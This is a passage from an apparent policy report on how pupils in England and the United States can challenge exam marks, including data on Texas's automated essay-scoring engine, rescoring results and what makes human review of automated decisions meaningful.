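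Success also varies greatly by paper. AQA changed the mark in 76 per cent of reviews of one GCSE economics paper, but in only 17 per cent of the 42,700 reviews of an English language paper. English marking may have been more accurate, or schools may have sent in weaker cases. Examiners may also be able to justify a wider range of marks for an English essay, in which case reviewers would have had to leave more doubtful marks unchanged.

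Few cases reach an appeal. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* (2026) counts 1,930 GCSE, AS and A level appeals in the 2024–25 school year, which changed 720 grades. Reviews in summer 2025 alone left about 229,000 challenged grades unchanged. Boards upheld 57 per cent of the appeals, so reviews evidently miss some real errors. That percentage overstates how often they do, because schools tend to appeal only their best cases, and some appeals concerned alleged cheating or arrangements for disabled pupils. Fewer than ten of the roughly 55 hearings led to a changed grade.

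### Which schools use the route

The figures by type of school are older. Scott's *Independent schools challenge twice as many exam results than state schools* reported an Ofqual analysis in which private schools queried one in eight A level results and state schools one in 13. FE Week's *Colleges challenge fewer exam grades than schools with less success* reported similar success rates, with private schools, academies and comprehensives each winning changes in about 16 per cent of their A level challenges and colleges in 15 per cent.

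Private schools gain more from challenging grades than comprehensives do, even though their challenges succeed at about the same rate. For every 1,000 A level results, a private school challenges 125 and gains about 20 higher grades, while a comprehensive challenges 77 and gains about 12. If the private school's extra challenges were hopeless, its success rate should be lower, so the comprehensive probably leaves some winnable cases unchallenged.

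Money is a plausible cause. A survey in Tes' *Revealed* (2025) suggested that state schools in the most deprived areas were six times as likely as private schools to pay for reviews themselves. Private schools can more easily pass the bill to parents. A state school that covers the fees has to choose which pupils' results to have reviewed, and its own interests may affect that choice, since raising a grade 3 to a 4 improves its published results.

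### The academic judgment rule

English exam boards will correct an unreasonable academic judgment, but universities' judgments are better protected from challenge. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles students' complaints in England and Wales, cannot consider the parts of a complaint that concern academic judgment. It can consider whether a university followed its rules, lost an essay or treated a student unfairly, but not whether an essay deserved a higher mark.

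The usual justification is that an adjudicator or judge who has never studied physics cannot sensibly re-mark a physics dissertation, and that where two physicists could reasonably differ, there is no single correct mark to find. Another argument, which also applies to schools, is fairness. If every complaint led to a new mark, people who complained would get a second chance at a higher mark within the reasonable range, while everyone else kept their first.

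Jim Dickinson argued in October 2026 that machine marking undermines the rule, in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card*, published by the British higher education publication Wonkhe. The adjudicator defines academic judgment as one for which "the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and does not accept that a judgment qualifies merely because an academic made it. In Dickinson's view, students can dispute whether an expert ever formed an opinion, because that is a question of fact, even though they cannot dispute the opinion itself.

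In a similar case already decided by the adjudicator, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The adjudicator found it reasonable to give the marker's own account more weight than a detection tool's result. Dickinson points out that this defence changes once AI is officially part of the marking. A university could reply that an academic checks and signs off every mark. But he cites Ofqual's observation that using AI saves no time if a person properly reviews every answer, so an academic is least likely to have judged the work when the arrangement saves money.

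The argument is convincing for universities, but it doesn't transfer directly to school exams. The 2004 Act does not cover GCSEs and A levels, and Ofqual's test concerns the mark, not who or what gave it. If software gives an essay 14 and a reasonable examiner could have done the same, the mark is not an error.

The detailed wording helps a pupil a little more. One kind of marking error is a failure to apply the criteria that "did not involve the exercise of academic judgment". If software exercises no academic judgment, all its misreadings of the criteria might count as this kind of error, and the pupil would not have to show that the mark was unreasonable. But the text better supports the board, which would answer that the opening words of the definition still require a mark that could not reasonably have been awarded, and that JCQ illustrates this kind of error with questions that have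 only a right or wrong answer.

The pupil's stronger argument is about how boards should design reviews in future. A reviewer leaves a colleague's mark of 14 alone partly out of respect for another expert's opinion, and that reason does not apply to a 14 given by software. The fairness argument still applies, because giving a fresh human mark only to pupils who ask would favour them over everyone else the software marked. A board that wanted both accuracy and fairness could let the reviewer mark the essay afresh and also check similar scripts that nobody had challenged.

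Dickinson's objection applies more strongly to marks given by teachers. Some GCSEs and A levels include coursework that the school marks, and Ofqual requires boards to let pupils seek a review of that mark before the school submits it. If a teacher copied the mark from a chatbot, the pupil can reasonably ask who judged the work. The boards do not collect data on these reviews, so nobody knows how well they work.

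### Records and grades in the United States

No national body in the United States offers pupils a comparable way to appeal. States set the rules for their own tests, and schools or districts decide whether to hear complaints about ordinary grades.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which covers schools that receive federal education money, lets parents ask for changes to any record that is inaccurate or misleading or that violates the child's privacy. If the school refuses, it must offer a hearing. If the parents lose, they can add a statement that the school must keep with the record.

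If a teacher gives an essay 88 and an office clerk types 78, FERPA entitles the parents to a correction. If the teacher gives the essay 78 and the parents believe it deserved 88, FERPA does not help them, because the record accurately shows the teacher's grade. The law's sponsors explained in 1974 that they did not intend its hearings to become a way of contesting grades.

A machine mark normally can't be corrected as inaccurate either. If the program scored the essay at 2 and the file shows a 2, the record is accurate. The ten-year-old whose program received only 64 of her 210 words has a better case, because a score presented as a mark for the whole essay but based on less than a third of it is arguably misleading. Schools would probably resist that reading, and the school's hearing may have no power over the state's testing company, which holds the faulty data.

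The courts offer little more. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the dismissal of Charlotte Horowitz, a medical student whose teachers judged her clinical work poor. The university had asked seven practising doctors for their views. Two would have let her graduate on time, two wanted her to leave immediately, and three favoured continued probation. The Court ruled that the Constitution did not require a formal hearing before an academic dismissal, because such a decision depends on expert evaluation, to which court methods are poorly suited.

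Three years earlier, in *Goss v. Lopez*, the Court had required schools to give pupils notice and some kind of hearing before suspending them for misconduct. A pupil suspended for cheating can therefore have a stronger claim to a hearing than one whose essay the school misjudged. This makes some sense, because a hearing can establish whether a pupil copied an answer more easily than whether her essay was good. But if a scanning fault removed two-thirds of the essay, the dispute is as factual as one about cheating.

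In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Court added that judges may override an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". That wording is close to Dickinson's argument. If software failed a pupil without anyone reading her essay, she could say that nobody exercised any judgment. She would first have to show that the result took away something the constitution protects, which is easier for a high school diploma than for one test score. The state could reply that experts used their judgment when they designed the test and checked the scoring engine against human scores.

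### A second opinion at public expense

When a school district evaluates a child under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, parents who disagree with the result can ask for an independent evaluation at public expense, by a qualified person whom the district does not employ. The district must then either pay for it or start a formal hearing to show that its own evaluation was appropriate. It may ask the parents why they disagree but cannot require them to explain.

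Suppose a district relies heavily on a computerised reading test when it concludes that an eight-year-old has no learning disability. If her parents think the test missed something, they can have an outside psychologist assess her again, and the district must consider the results if they meet its criteria for evaluations. The parents do not have to show that software made the decision, find the fault in the test or identify a broken rule.

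By contrast, an English school has to locate the marking error before the board will accept an appeal. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the US Supreme Court placed the burden of proof on whichever side seeks a hearing, usually the parents. It reasoned that the independent evaluation gives them "an expert with the firepower to match the opposition".

The district must consider the outside evaluation but need not adopt its findings. Parents get only one at public expense for each district evaluation they dispute, and they cannot use this right to contest an ordinary state test or a class grade. Parents with more education are more likely to know that the right exists.

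A full evaluation takes a specialist many hours, so nobody could offer one to every pupil who disputes an exam grade. Rereading one essay takes minutes, though, and an exam board could apply the same principle more cheaply by either paying for an outside examiner's mark or explaining why its own mark was sound. The principle suits predictions even better, because a new assessment of the child may be the only evidence that can contradict the software.

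### Whether the pupil should be able to appeal

Pupils at English schools cannot challenge a result themselves. Their school must make the request, and JCQ treats it as malpractice if the school seeks a clerical re-check or review of marking without the pupil's written consent. Under JCQ's *Appeals FAQs*, a school may decline to appeal if the grounds are not permitted or it sees no sound rationale. The pupil can then use the school's internal procedure, in which the school reviews its own decision.

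Private candidates, such as home-educated teenagers, can make requests directly to the exam board, a right that school pupils lack. Ofqual used to forbid boards to accept direct requests from school pupils. In *GCSE, AS and A level marking reviews and appeals* (2016), it announced that it was lifting this ban and leaving the choice to the boards, which still accept requests for these pupils only from their schools. The boards could change this without any new law.

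The main argument for letting pupils appeal directly is that the grade is theirs, while the school also has its budget and published results to consider. Under data protection rules in force since February 2026, a pupil in England could already contest, without her school's permission, an important grade that an exam board had let software alone decide. A pupil given an equally wrong mark by a human examiner would still need that permission, and the difference is hard to defend.

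Schools are useful gatekeepers. A chemistry teacher can tell one pupil that her mark of 52 is fair, and can spot the overlooked calculation that supports another pupil's appeal. Boards reject appeals that do not state clear grounds, and few 16-year-olds could write the grounds alone. If requests doubled from the present 302,000 grades, urgent reviews might also slow down for pupils whose university places depend on them.

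These reasons support letting the school advise the pupil more strongly than they support giving it the final say. Boards could keep the present route and also accept direct applications from pupils whose schools had refused. Teachers would continue to screen most cases, and the extra requests would come only from pupils who still disagreed after hearing the school's reasons.

A more serious objection is that appeals favour families with money and time. Parents who can pay £45 a paper, employ a tutor to read the script and write a persuasive letter will use a new right to appeal more than parents who work nights. Since grades that change almost always rise, unequal use would produce unequal grades. The objection has force, but private schools already challenged more results under a system that schools control, so denying pupils the right to appeal would not remove the advantage.

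Tes reported that the Scottish Qualifications Authority introduced charges of £10 to £40 for unsuccessful requests in 2014, amid fears that they would deter state schools. The authority later made appeals free and let pupils bring them directly. According to Independent School Management's *Scottish independent schools more likely to win exam grade appeals*, state school pupils then made 36,590 appeals, of which 9.8 per cent succeeded, and private school pupils made 2,700, of which 12.8 per cent succeeded. Without the number of exam entries from each sector, we cannot tell which pupils were more likely to appeal. Success rates still differed under the free, direct route, perhaps because private school pupils had better advice or stronger evidence.

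The objection therefore applies most strongly to fees and to any system that reviews marks only after a complaint. An exam board can reduce both problems by checking, at its own expense, scripts within a mark or two of an important boundary before it issues results. Pupils further from a boundary, or whose marks are wrong by more, would still need a right to request a review.

### When parent and child disagree

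Parents and children do not always want the same thing from an appeal. Suppose a father wants a review of his 16-year-old daughter's grade 5, hoping for a 6, but she is one mark above the boundary for a 5 and needs that grade for college. JCQ's rules protect her by requiring her consent. If she wants the review and he will not pay, the rules do not help her unless the school covers the fee. Letting her apply directly would help only if the board also waived the fee for those who could not afford it.

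American law gives older pupils less say. FERPA rights belong to the parents until the child turns 18 or enters college, so a 17-year-old in high school cannot insist on correcting her own record. Parents also hold the right to an independent evaluation, so they can request one that a 15-year-old does not want, or accept a district's finding that she thinks is wrong.

A fairer rule would let either the parent or the pupil start an appeal, and let an older pupil stop one, because she bears the result if the grade falls. England already lets GCSE pupils accept that risk by signing a form, and asking for a check requires no more maturity. A seven-year-old cannot weigh the same risk, so her parents have to decide, but a teacher or official can still ask her what happened during the test, since she may be the only person who knows that, for example, the screen froze.

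## What re-marking reveals about machine and human scores

In England, an exam board's reviewer must leave a mark alone if a reasonable examiner could have given it. In Texas, a person who rescores a pupil's answer gives it a fresh score, so rescores there show how often a person disagrees with the first score. Since December 2023, software has given most of those first scores. Most of the rescoring figures are weak evidence that the software marks children too harshly, though school leaders have taken them as a sign that it does.

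### How Texas scores a written answer

Texas redesigned its STAAR tests in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the Texas Education Agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The agency later told The Austin Chronicle that it had cut almost 10,000 of about 15,000 scorers. The figures differ, but in both accounts the workforce shrank by about two-thirds. The agency estimates that having people score every answer would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. That is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million pupils who took a reading test in spring 2026.

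The agency built the software, which it calls an automated scoring engine, by collecting 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. The engine measures features such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and paragraphing, as well as some related to meaning, and learns which combinations earned which scores. It has a separate model for each question.

The testing company Cambium Assessment started with those answers and then retrained the engine, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on that spring's reading and writing tests. People scored a random tenth of the new answers. Cambium used about 2,500 to 8,100 of these scores for each essay question to adjust the engine, which then scored every answer again.

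An essay is worth ten points, six for ideas and four for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. The engine scores every answer in English, while people score all the Spanish-language tests. In spring 2024 about 28 per cent of the 9.7 million English answers also went to human scorers, who did not see the engine's score and whose score replaced it. An answer could go to a person for three reasons:

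- **Random check:** the system picked it as part of the random tenth.
- **Unusual answer:** it contained many words the engine had not met, or its score looked odd.
- **Low confidence:** the engine's score was among the tenth least likely to match a human one.

The engine automatically gave some answers a zero that no person checked. These were essays of eight words or fewer, essays with at least 80 per cent of their text copied from the passage or the question, blank answers, refusals and answers mainly in Spanish. They made up 10 per cent of all essays and nearly 16 per cent of those by third-graders, who are eight or nine years old. Most of the zeros were probably right, since an essay of eight words can hardly earn points. But if a technical fault passed on only the first eight words of a longer essay, the engine would give it zero and nobody would check it.

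### Requests, fees and results

Texas districts request rescores through the state's online testing system. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a district must supply a purchase order number, and it pays $50 if the score does not improve. Parents can also request a rescore. Agency officials told the San Antonio Report in 2024 that the fee was older than machine scoring. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) adds that a rescore can raise a score but not lower it.

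Menchaca reports how many requests there were for reading tests each spring, and the Longview newspaper reports the 2025 results as of late July.

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

The last figure is valid only if the agency counts requests and raised scores in the same way, which is not certain. Dallas asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, but the table shows only 2,758 requests for the whole state, so the two counts must use different units or cover different tests.

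On the same assumption, schools made about 43,000 more requests in 2026 than in 2025 and won about 7,000 more increases, so roughly one in six of the extra requests succeeded. Schools probably sent their strongest cases first, but this rate still suggests that many pupils whose schools never asked would also have gained points.

The fees for unsuccessful requests in 2026 would come to about $2.6 million, or roughly $190 for each score raised. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of the 59 tests the district submitted for re-marking received higher scores, and seven pupils went from failing an English exam to passing it. One of the seven could stay in a basketball class, and another had room for an advanced course. At $50 each, the 37 tests whose scores did not rise would have cost the district $1,850. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that many parents at the school, where most families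 have low incomes, would risk the fee themselves.

In Dallas, 35 per cent of 5,420 re-marked tests received higher scores in 2025. In Alpine, a West Texas district of about 900 pupils, 37 per cent of 79 did. Both rates are above the state average, perhaps because these districts chose more carefully which tests to submit.

A higher score can also come too late to count in a school's initial rating. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Arlington's 2025 school ratings did not include the 4,370 rescores, although the district had requested them on time. The Austin Chronicle later reported that 38 Arlington schools received higher scores that December, and that some moved from an F to a D. By then, pupils and schools had spent months with the lower results.

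### Why one success in five proves little

When two equally careful people score the same essay and disagree, the second score should be higher about half the time. In 2024, Texas had two people score each essay in a random sample, and their scores for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed in about 36 per cent of cases. A second person would therefore give a higher score for ideas to about 18 per cent of essays, even if neither reader had done anything wrong.

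This is close to the 21 per cent of requests that succeeded in 2026. The comparison is rough because requests also cover short answers, on which people agree more often, and schools pick cases they expect to win. But when scores can only rise, ordinary disagreement in marking looks like the correction of errors. If Texas had also lowered scores, some of the pupils whose schools requested re-marking would have lost points.

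A court made a similar point in July 2025, when it ruled against a group of districts that had sued over the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". The state told Alpine's superintendent that such differences came from the difficulty of judging writing, and that schools mostly appeal cases they have a reasonable chance of winning.

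The judge's reasoning is sound for a single essay whose score rises from 5 to 6. It is weaker as a general defence for the state, because the state trains its engine to copy human scores and uses the human score whenever it has both. The agency has made human judgment its standard, so it cannot easily dismiss a human score that favours the pupil.

The third-grade results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement between markers. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for re-marking in 2025, and 85 per cent received higher scores. Nearly 40 per cent rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that schools submitted. Two careful readers would not differ in the same direction that often, or by that much. Schools may have chosen their cases very well, for instance by submitting essays that a teacher thought good but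 that had scored zero, and in that case the teachers had found real errors.

It is unclear whether the engine caused those errors, because the published third-grade results do not separate machine scores from human ones. The automatic zeros are one possible cause, since a wrongly applied rule would produce large jumps like these, but the agency has not said so.

Third-grade scores were odd again the next year. Teach the Vote's *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from a Texas teachers' association, reports that no third-grader received full marks for the 2026 essay. The question or the marking criteria may have been too hard, rather than the engine being at fault. People scored about 106,000 third-grade essays in 2024, and if they scored a similar number in 2026, they gave no full marks either.

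### Who gave the scores that went up

Software had given 58 per cent of the reading scores that Texas raised in 2026, and people had given 42 per cent. If 2026 resembled 2024, software gave about 72 per cent of all final scores, so a human score was almost twice as likely to be raised as a machine score.

This does not show that people score less accurately, because the two groups of answers are different. Most of the answers that people score reach them because the engine has low confidence in its own score, and people find these answers difficult too. On short answers, two people agreed 85 per cent of the time in the random sample and 79 per cent of the time on the low-confidence answers. The engine's agreement with people fell much more, from 87 to 73 per cent, so sending those answers to people was sensible. It also left the human scorers with more of the answers on which a second reader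 is likely to disagree.

Nobody outside the agency can tell how many requests concerned machine scores. If 80 per cent of the 2026 requests were about machine scores, about 15 per cent of those succeeded, compared with 43 per cent of the requests about human scores. If only 58 per cent were, 21 per cent of each kind succeeded.

A fair comparison would be between the success rate of answers sent to a person at random and that of machine-scored answers of similar difficulty. The state records why it sent each answer to a person, so it could publish this comparison.

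The agency prefers another figure, the share of all written answers on the reading tests whose scores changed. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) puts it at less than 0.5 per cent. That share depends heavily on how many rescores schools requested, and they requested very few, so it cannot be used to estimate how many scores were wrong.

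### What the random sample adds

The best evidence on the Texas engine comes from randomly selected answers that people also scored. Schools had no part in choosing them, and the human scorers did not know the engine's scores. The spring 2024 sample had about 288,000 essays. The engine contains two models that imitate two human readers, and the table shows how often each pair gave the same score, averaged over the eight tests for different grades.

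| Pair | Ideas, scale 0–3 | Conventions, scale 0–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 64% | 69% |
| A person and the engine's first model | 66% | 67% |
| A person and the engine's second model | 69% | 72% |

The engine agreed with human markers about as often as they agreed with each other, and its average scores were close to theirs. In most grades it gave slightly more points for ideas than they did, so the sample is not evidence that the engine was generally harsh that year.

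Cambium, which supplies the engine, produced the report. It had trained the engine on some of the essays in the sample, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. But the results were similar on a smaller set of essays that Cambium had kept out of the training.

A more important limit is that Cambium removed the automatic zeros before it calculated agreement. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the rules that give a child no points without any human check. Having people read a few thousand of the answers scored this way each year would be inexpensive.

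Scores that agree on average can also differ widely for many individual essays. On the final six-point scale for ideas, the engine matched the human score exactly for 54 per cent of essays and differed by at least two points for about 10 per cent. Leaving aside the automatic zeros, just under two million essays that spring were scored by the engine alone. The hardest essays had gone to people, so large differences were probably less common among the rest. Even at a rate of 5 per cent, a human score would have differed by at least two points for about 100,000 essays. If half of those differences were in the pupil's favour, about 50,000 pupils would have gained, compared with 2,758 requests.

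Many of those 50,000 would also have received different scores from another pair of readers. The study does not show how many, because the final human score is the sum of two readers' scores and nobody assigned a second pair.

### How often human examiners agree

England has better data on human marking. In research published in 2018, Ofqual used scripts for which senior examiners had agreed a mark. Exam boards had slipped these scripts into ordinary examiners' batches to check their work. Ofqual estimated how likely a pupil was to get the grade that the senior examiners' marking would have produced. The probability was about 96 per cent in mathematics, 61 per cent in English language, 56 per cent in history and 52 per cent in the combined English language and literature course.

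Where grade boundaries are close together, an ordinary difference between reasonable examiners is enough to change the grade, so these percentages do not mean that nearly half of English grades resulted from careless marking. Most of the pupils affected were one grade out. In September 2020 Ofqual's acting chief regulator, Glenys Stacey, told a parliamentary committee that grades were reliable to one grade either way.

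A scoring engine that agreed perfectly with one examiner would also disagree with other examiners wherever that examiner did. Requiring an engine to agree with examiners more often than they agree with each other therefore makes little sense as a test of accuracy. An engine is more useful if its errors are small and do not favour any group, and if it always gives the same essay the same score.

A harsh examiner affects only a few hundred scripts, but a fault in a scoring engine affects every pupil who answered the question, so the errors do not average out across a school. Teachers may also find such a fault harder to spot, because low scores in every class may lead them to conclude that the question was difficult.

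### Tests of language models

Schools and testing companies increasingly use large language models like those behind ChatGPT, though Texas does not. Published tests of these models on children's writing have had mixed results.

Kathrin Seßler and colleagues, in *Can AI grade your essays?* (2025), compared how five language models and 37 teachers rated 20 essays by German pupils in years 7 and 8. The teachers rated each essay on ten criteria, including the logic of the plot and the quality of expression. The best model, OpenAI's o1, ranked the essays much as the teachers did overall, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models were closer to the teachers on language than on content, and they tended to give higher marks than the teachers did.

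In an ETS trial, GPT-4o scored American pupils' essays nearly a point lower on average than human raters did, on a six-point scale. If the gap is the same for everyone, the testing company can easily correct it by adding the difference to every score. Correcting it is much harder if it varies with the kind of essay or pupil, as it did for Asian American students in that trial.

Twenty essays are too few to say much about rare mistakes, and the size of the gaps is out of date because several generations of models have appeared since both tests. The tests still show that a new model may not err in the same direction as the last one. When a company replaces the model in its marking software, it has to compare the new scores with human ones again, for each question and each group of pupils.

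### Pupils still learning English

About 23 per cent of the answers in the Texas random sample came from pupils still learning English, whom the state calls emergent bilingual. The engine agreed with human scorers at least as often on their essays as on other pupils'. Its scores for ideas matched the human scores exactly in 57 per cent of cases for English learners and 51 per cent for white pupils. Part of this difference may arise because lower scores are easier to agree on. Agreement was equal for the two groups, at 0.87 out of 1, on a statistic that allows for chance agreement and counts large gaps more heavily. The engine's average scores for English learners were very slightly higher than the human ones.

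The automated scoring did worse on short answers. When Cambium looked only at English learners, one of the eight two-point questions failed the state's standards for agreement. One also failed when it looked only at boys.

Because the engine copies human scorers, these results cannot show whether the engine or the scorers treat English learners fairly. Both may score a child's ideas too low because the child's grammar is weak. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the idea scores of essays that express the same ideas in stronger and weaker English.

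Some of the automatic rules also affect these pupils more. A child who answers mainly in Spanish on the English test gets an automatic zero. Human scorers also reject answers in the wrong language, so the zero may follow the rules of the test, but nobody checks that the engine identified the language correctly. Answers with many unfamiliar words do go to an expert human scorer. In 2024 the experts gave nearly all of these answers zero, so Cambium suggested that the state might stop sending them. That would save money, but it would remove a check that protects children with very unusual spelling.

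English learners in Texas also take TELPAS, which measures their progress in English. Part of the test is scored by the same mix of engine and people. A rescore of a speaking or writing answer also costs the district $50 if the score does not improve.

### One point from the next level

Texas reports results in performance levels as well as points. On the spring 2026 third-grade mathematics test, a child with 21 points out of 37 reached Approaches and a child with 22 reached Meets, according to the Texas Education Agency's *2026 STAAR Raw Scores and Scale Scores* (2026). Small errors matter most for pupils near such a boundary, and a state can easily identify those pupils.

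Suppose a reading test has a boundary at 30 points, and 100 pupils deserve each total from 25 to 35. The scoring is exactly right for 40 per cent of them. It is one point too low for 20 per cent and one point too high for another 20 per cent, and it is two points out in each direction for 10 per cent. Of the 1,100 pupils, 660 have the wrong total. But only 80 have the wrong level:

- 30 of the pupils who deserve 30 points, and 10 of those who deserve 31, land below the boundary.
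- 30 of the pupils who deserve 29 points, and 10 of those who deserve 28, land on or above it.

Checking the work of everyone who scored just under the boundary is therefore an efficient way to find the most harmful errors. In the example, 100 pupils scored 29, and 30 of them deserve to pass. A person who rereads those 100 essays can find three-quarters of the 40 pupils who wrongly failed. The check misses the other ten, who deserve 30 but scored 28.

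Texas now does something very similar. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a state law, House Bill 8, requires people to rescore certain reading tests, without waiting for a request, from the 2027–28 school year. The agency started early, with the high school English tests of December 2025, and rescores the essay when a pupil's total is one point short of the next level. Districts receive a report with the old and new scores and can still file their own requests (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

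The people who rescore make errors too. Suppose they are as accurate as the original scoring, and that an automatic rescore, like a requested one, can never lower a score. Of the 100 pupils with 29 points, rescoring will move up 23 who deserve to pass and 14 who do not. The number who wrongly fail drops from 40 to 17, while the number who wrongly pass rises from 40 to 54. This is probably a good trade-off for a test that decides whether a child has to take remedial classes. It would be harder to defend for a test that allocates a limited number of university places, because each undeserved pass takes a place from somebody else.

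The automatic rescores are probably not among the 64,489 requests of spring 2026, because Menchaca's figures count requests and an automatic rescore does not need one. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR Grades 3–8 2026 Test Administration Reporting Student Data File Format* also has a new, separate field for automatic rescores. It is less clear whether the 13,300 raised scores include them. If they do, fewer than one request in five succeeded. Otherwise, the state corrected more than 13,300 scores in 2026 and fixed some errors before schools could challenge them, which may partly explain why the success rate fell.

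### Errors that nobody looks for

In Massachusetts, about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays received wrong scores, including the one whose score went from zero to six out of seven. Nobody would have corrected them if a teacher in Lowell had not compared a score with an essay. She had a good chance of noticing this error because a zero for a strong essay is obviously wrong. If the same fault had turned a six into a four, the score would have seemed disappointing but plausible.

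The 1,400 essays were less than 0.2 per cent of the total. If Massachusetts had tested its engine as Texas does, by having people score a random tenth of essays, the sample would have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays, but overall agreement between the engine and people would have dropped by less than 0.2 percentage points. For final essay scores, Texas flags a question if a measure of agreement that gives more weight to large gaps falls below 0.7, or if the engine's average differs from the human average by more than 0.15 of a standard deviation. So few errors would hardly change either figure, so a state could meet both standards despite 1,400 absurd scores.

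To find them, somebody has to examine the largest differences in the sample and ask what the essays have in common. The Texas engine sends some odd scores to people, for example when a very short essay gets more than the minimum score. That rule mainly keeps the state from giving undeserved marks. The report on spring 2024 describes no matching rule for a long essay that gets zero, though such a rule would protect pupils from the error that the teacher in Lowell found.

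In 2026, subject experts at the Texas agency found a much larger error in their annual review of more than 1.6 million exams, without anyone having requested a re-mark. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reported that about 27,200 pupils received extra credit for answers in which they had typed a number, a word or a short phrase. The essay engine had not scored any of these answers. The review raised about twice as many pupils' scores as all the requests that year, and it helped pupils whose schools would never have paid $50 to have the answers checked.

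David DeMatthews, an education researcher at the University of Texas, worries more about whether states will keep monitoring scoring software than about whether they choose software or people. "People stop checking," he told the Chronicle. The risk may grow as machine scoring becomes routine. New Jersey adopted it for its state tests in 2026. A family there with a disappointing score will usually have no reason to suspect the software, because a mistaken three out of five looks like any other three.

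## Human review: before the decision or on request

Few families question a plausible mark, so it matters a good deal whether a person checks it before it counts or only when somebody asks. "Human review" can mean three arrangements, and a school may use all three in the same week.

Sometimes the software only provides a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. Suppose a program recommends the middle maths group for a 12-year-old boy. The head of maths looks at his classwork, remembers that he spent a month in hospital, and puts him in the top group.

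Sometimes a person checks every automated judgment before it is used. For example, software marks 30 essays, and the teacher approves or changes every mark before any of them goes into a school report. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a language model proposes the scores and the instructor stays responsible for the grades.

When human review happens only on request, no one checks an automated judgment unless the family questions it. For example, a girl's parents might receive an online test result that rates her reading at the level of a child three years younger. Her teacher would look at the test only if they questioned the result.

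A pupil has the most legal rights when a person reviews an automated decision only at her request. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses "human involvement" for a person's part in taking the decision and "human intervention" for a later review that the pupil requests. If a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, the pupil has no right to an intervention, so the law gives her one or the other but does not promise both.

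Someone affected by an automated decision may not know that a person was involved in it. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, note that individuals have no right to find out about or contact the person who took part in such a decision.

Suppose software marks 1,000 pupils' work and gets 50 marks wrong. A teacher who checks every mark and catches half the errors corrects 25. If reviewers instead check marks only on request, and correct nine in ten of the wrong marks they see, 28 of the 50 pupils with wrong marks would have to ask for a review to get as many corrected. In England, schools challenge fewer than one grade in twenty. But checking every mark requires 1,000 readings, and it is uncertain whether a teacher who can see the software's mark would catch half its errors.

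### What makes a review meaningful

Under the 2018 European guidance, human review should be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have authority and competence and consider the relevant data. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) adds that the reviewer should understand the system's limitations and act before the organisation applies the decision. These conditions apply to every individual decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

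Under the same draft, a person who only feeds data into a system does not count as involved in its decision. That would make it hard to defend Ofqual's claim that teachers' rankings made the 2020 grades human decisions. The ICO had still not finished the guidance in mid-November 2026.

Courts have looked at what reviewers actually do. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic, although a lower court had accepted the company's account of its staff's role. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said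 it would appeal.

People involved in an automated decision may lack the authority to change it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, says that Ofqual's external advisers had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Reviewers may also leave a result alone because they fear the consequences of overruling a machine that turns out to be right. If a school makes teachers justify every changed mark in writing but requires no explanation from those who approve marks, the teachers have little real authority to change them.

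These requirements can be put as four questions. The table applies them to a teacher who approves 30 suggested marks in ten minutes.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | The teacher with 30 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Could she change the mark? | The school's rules, and whether a change costs her more trouble than approval | Yes, if she can simply type in another mark |
| Did she know enough? | Her knowledge of the subject and of the software's usual mistakes | Enough about writing, but perhaps not about the software |
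| Could she see the evidence? | Access to the pupil's original work | Depends on what the screen shows |
| Could the result have been different? | Time spent, marks changed and any record of her reasons | Not for most of the class |

### Thirty marks in ten minutes

Suppose the essays are 210 words long, like the ten-year-old's on beehives. At 240 words a minute, the teacher would need more than 50 seconds to read each one and about 26 minutes to read all 30. In ten minutes the teacher could have read at most 11, so at least 19 pupils received marks that nobody had considered.

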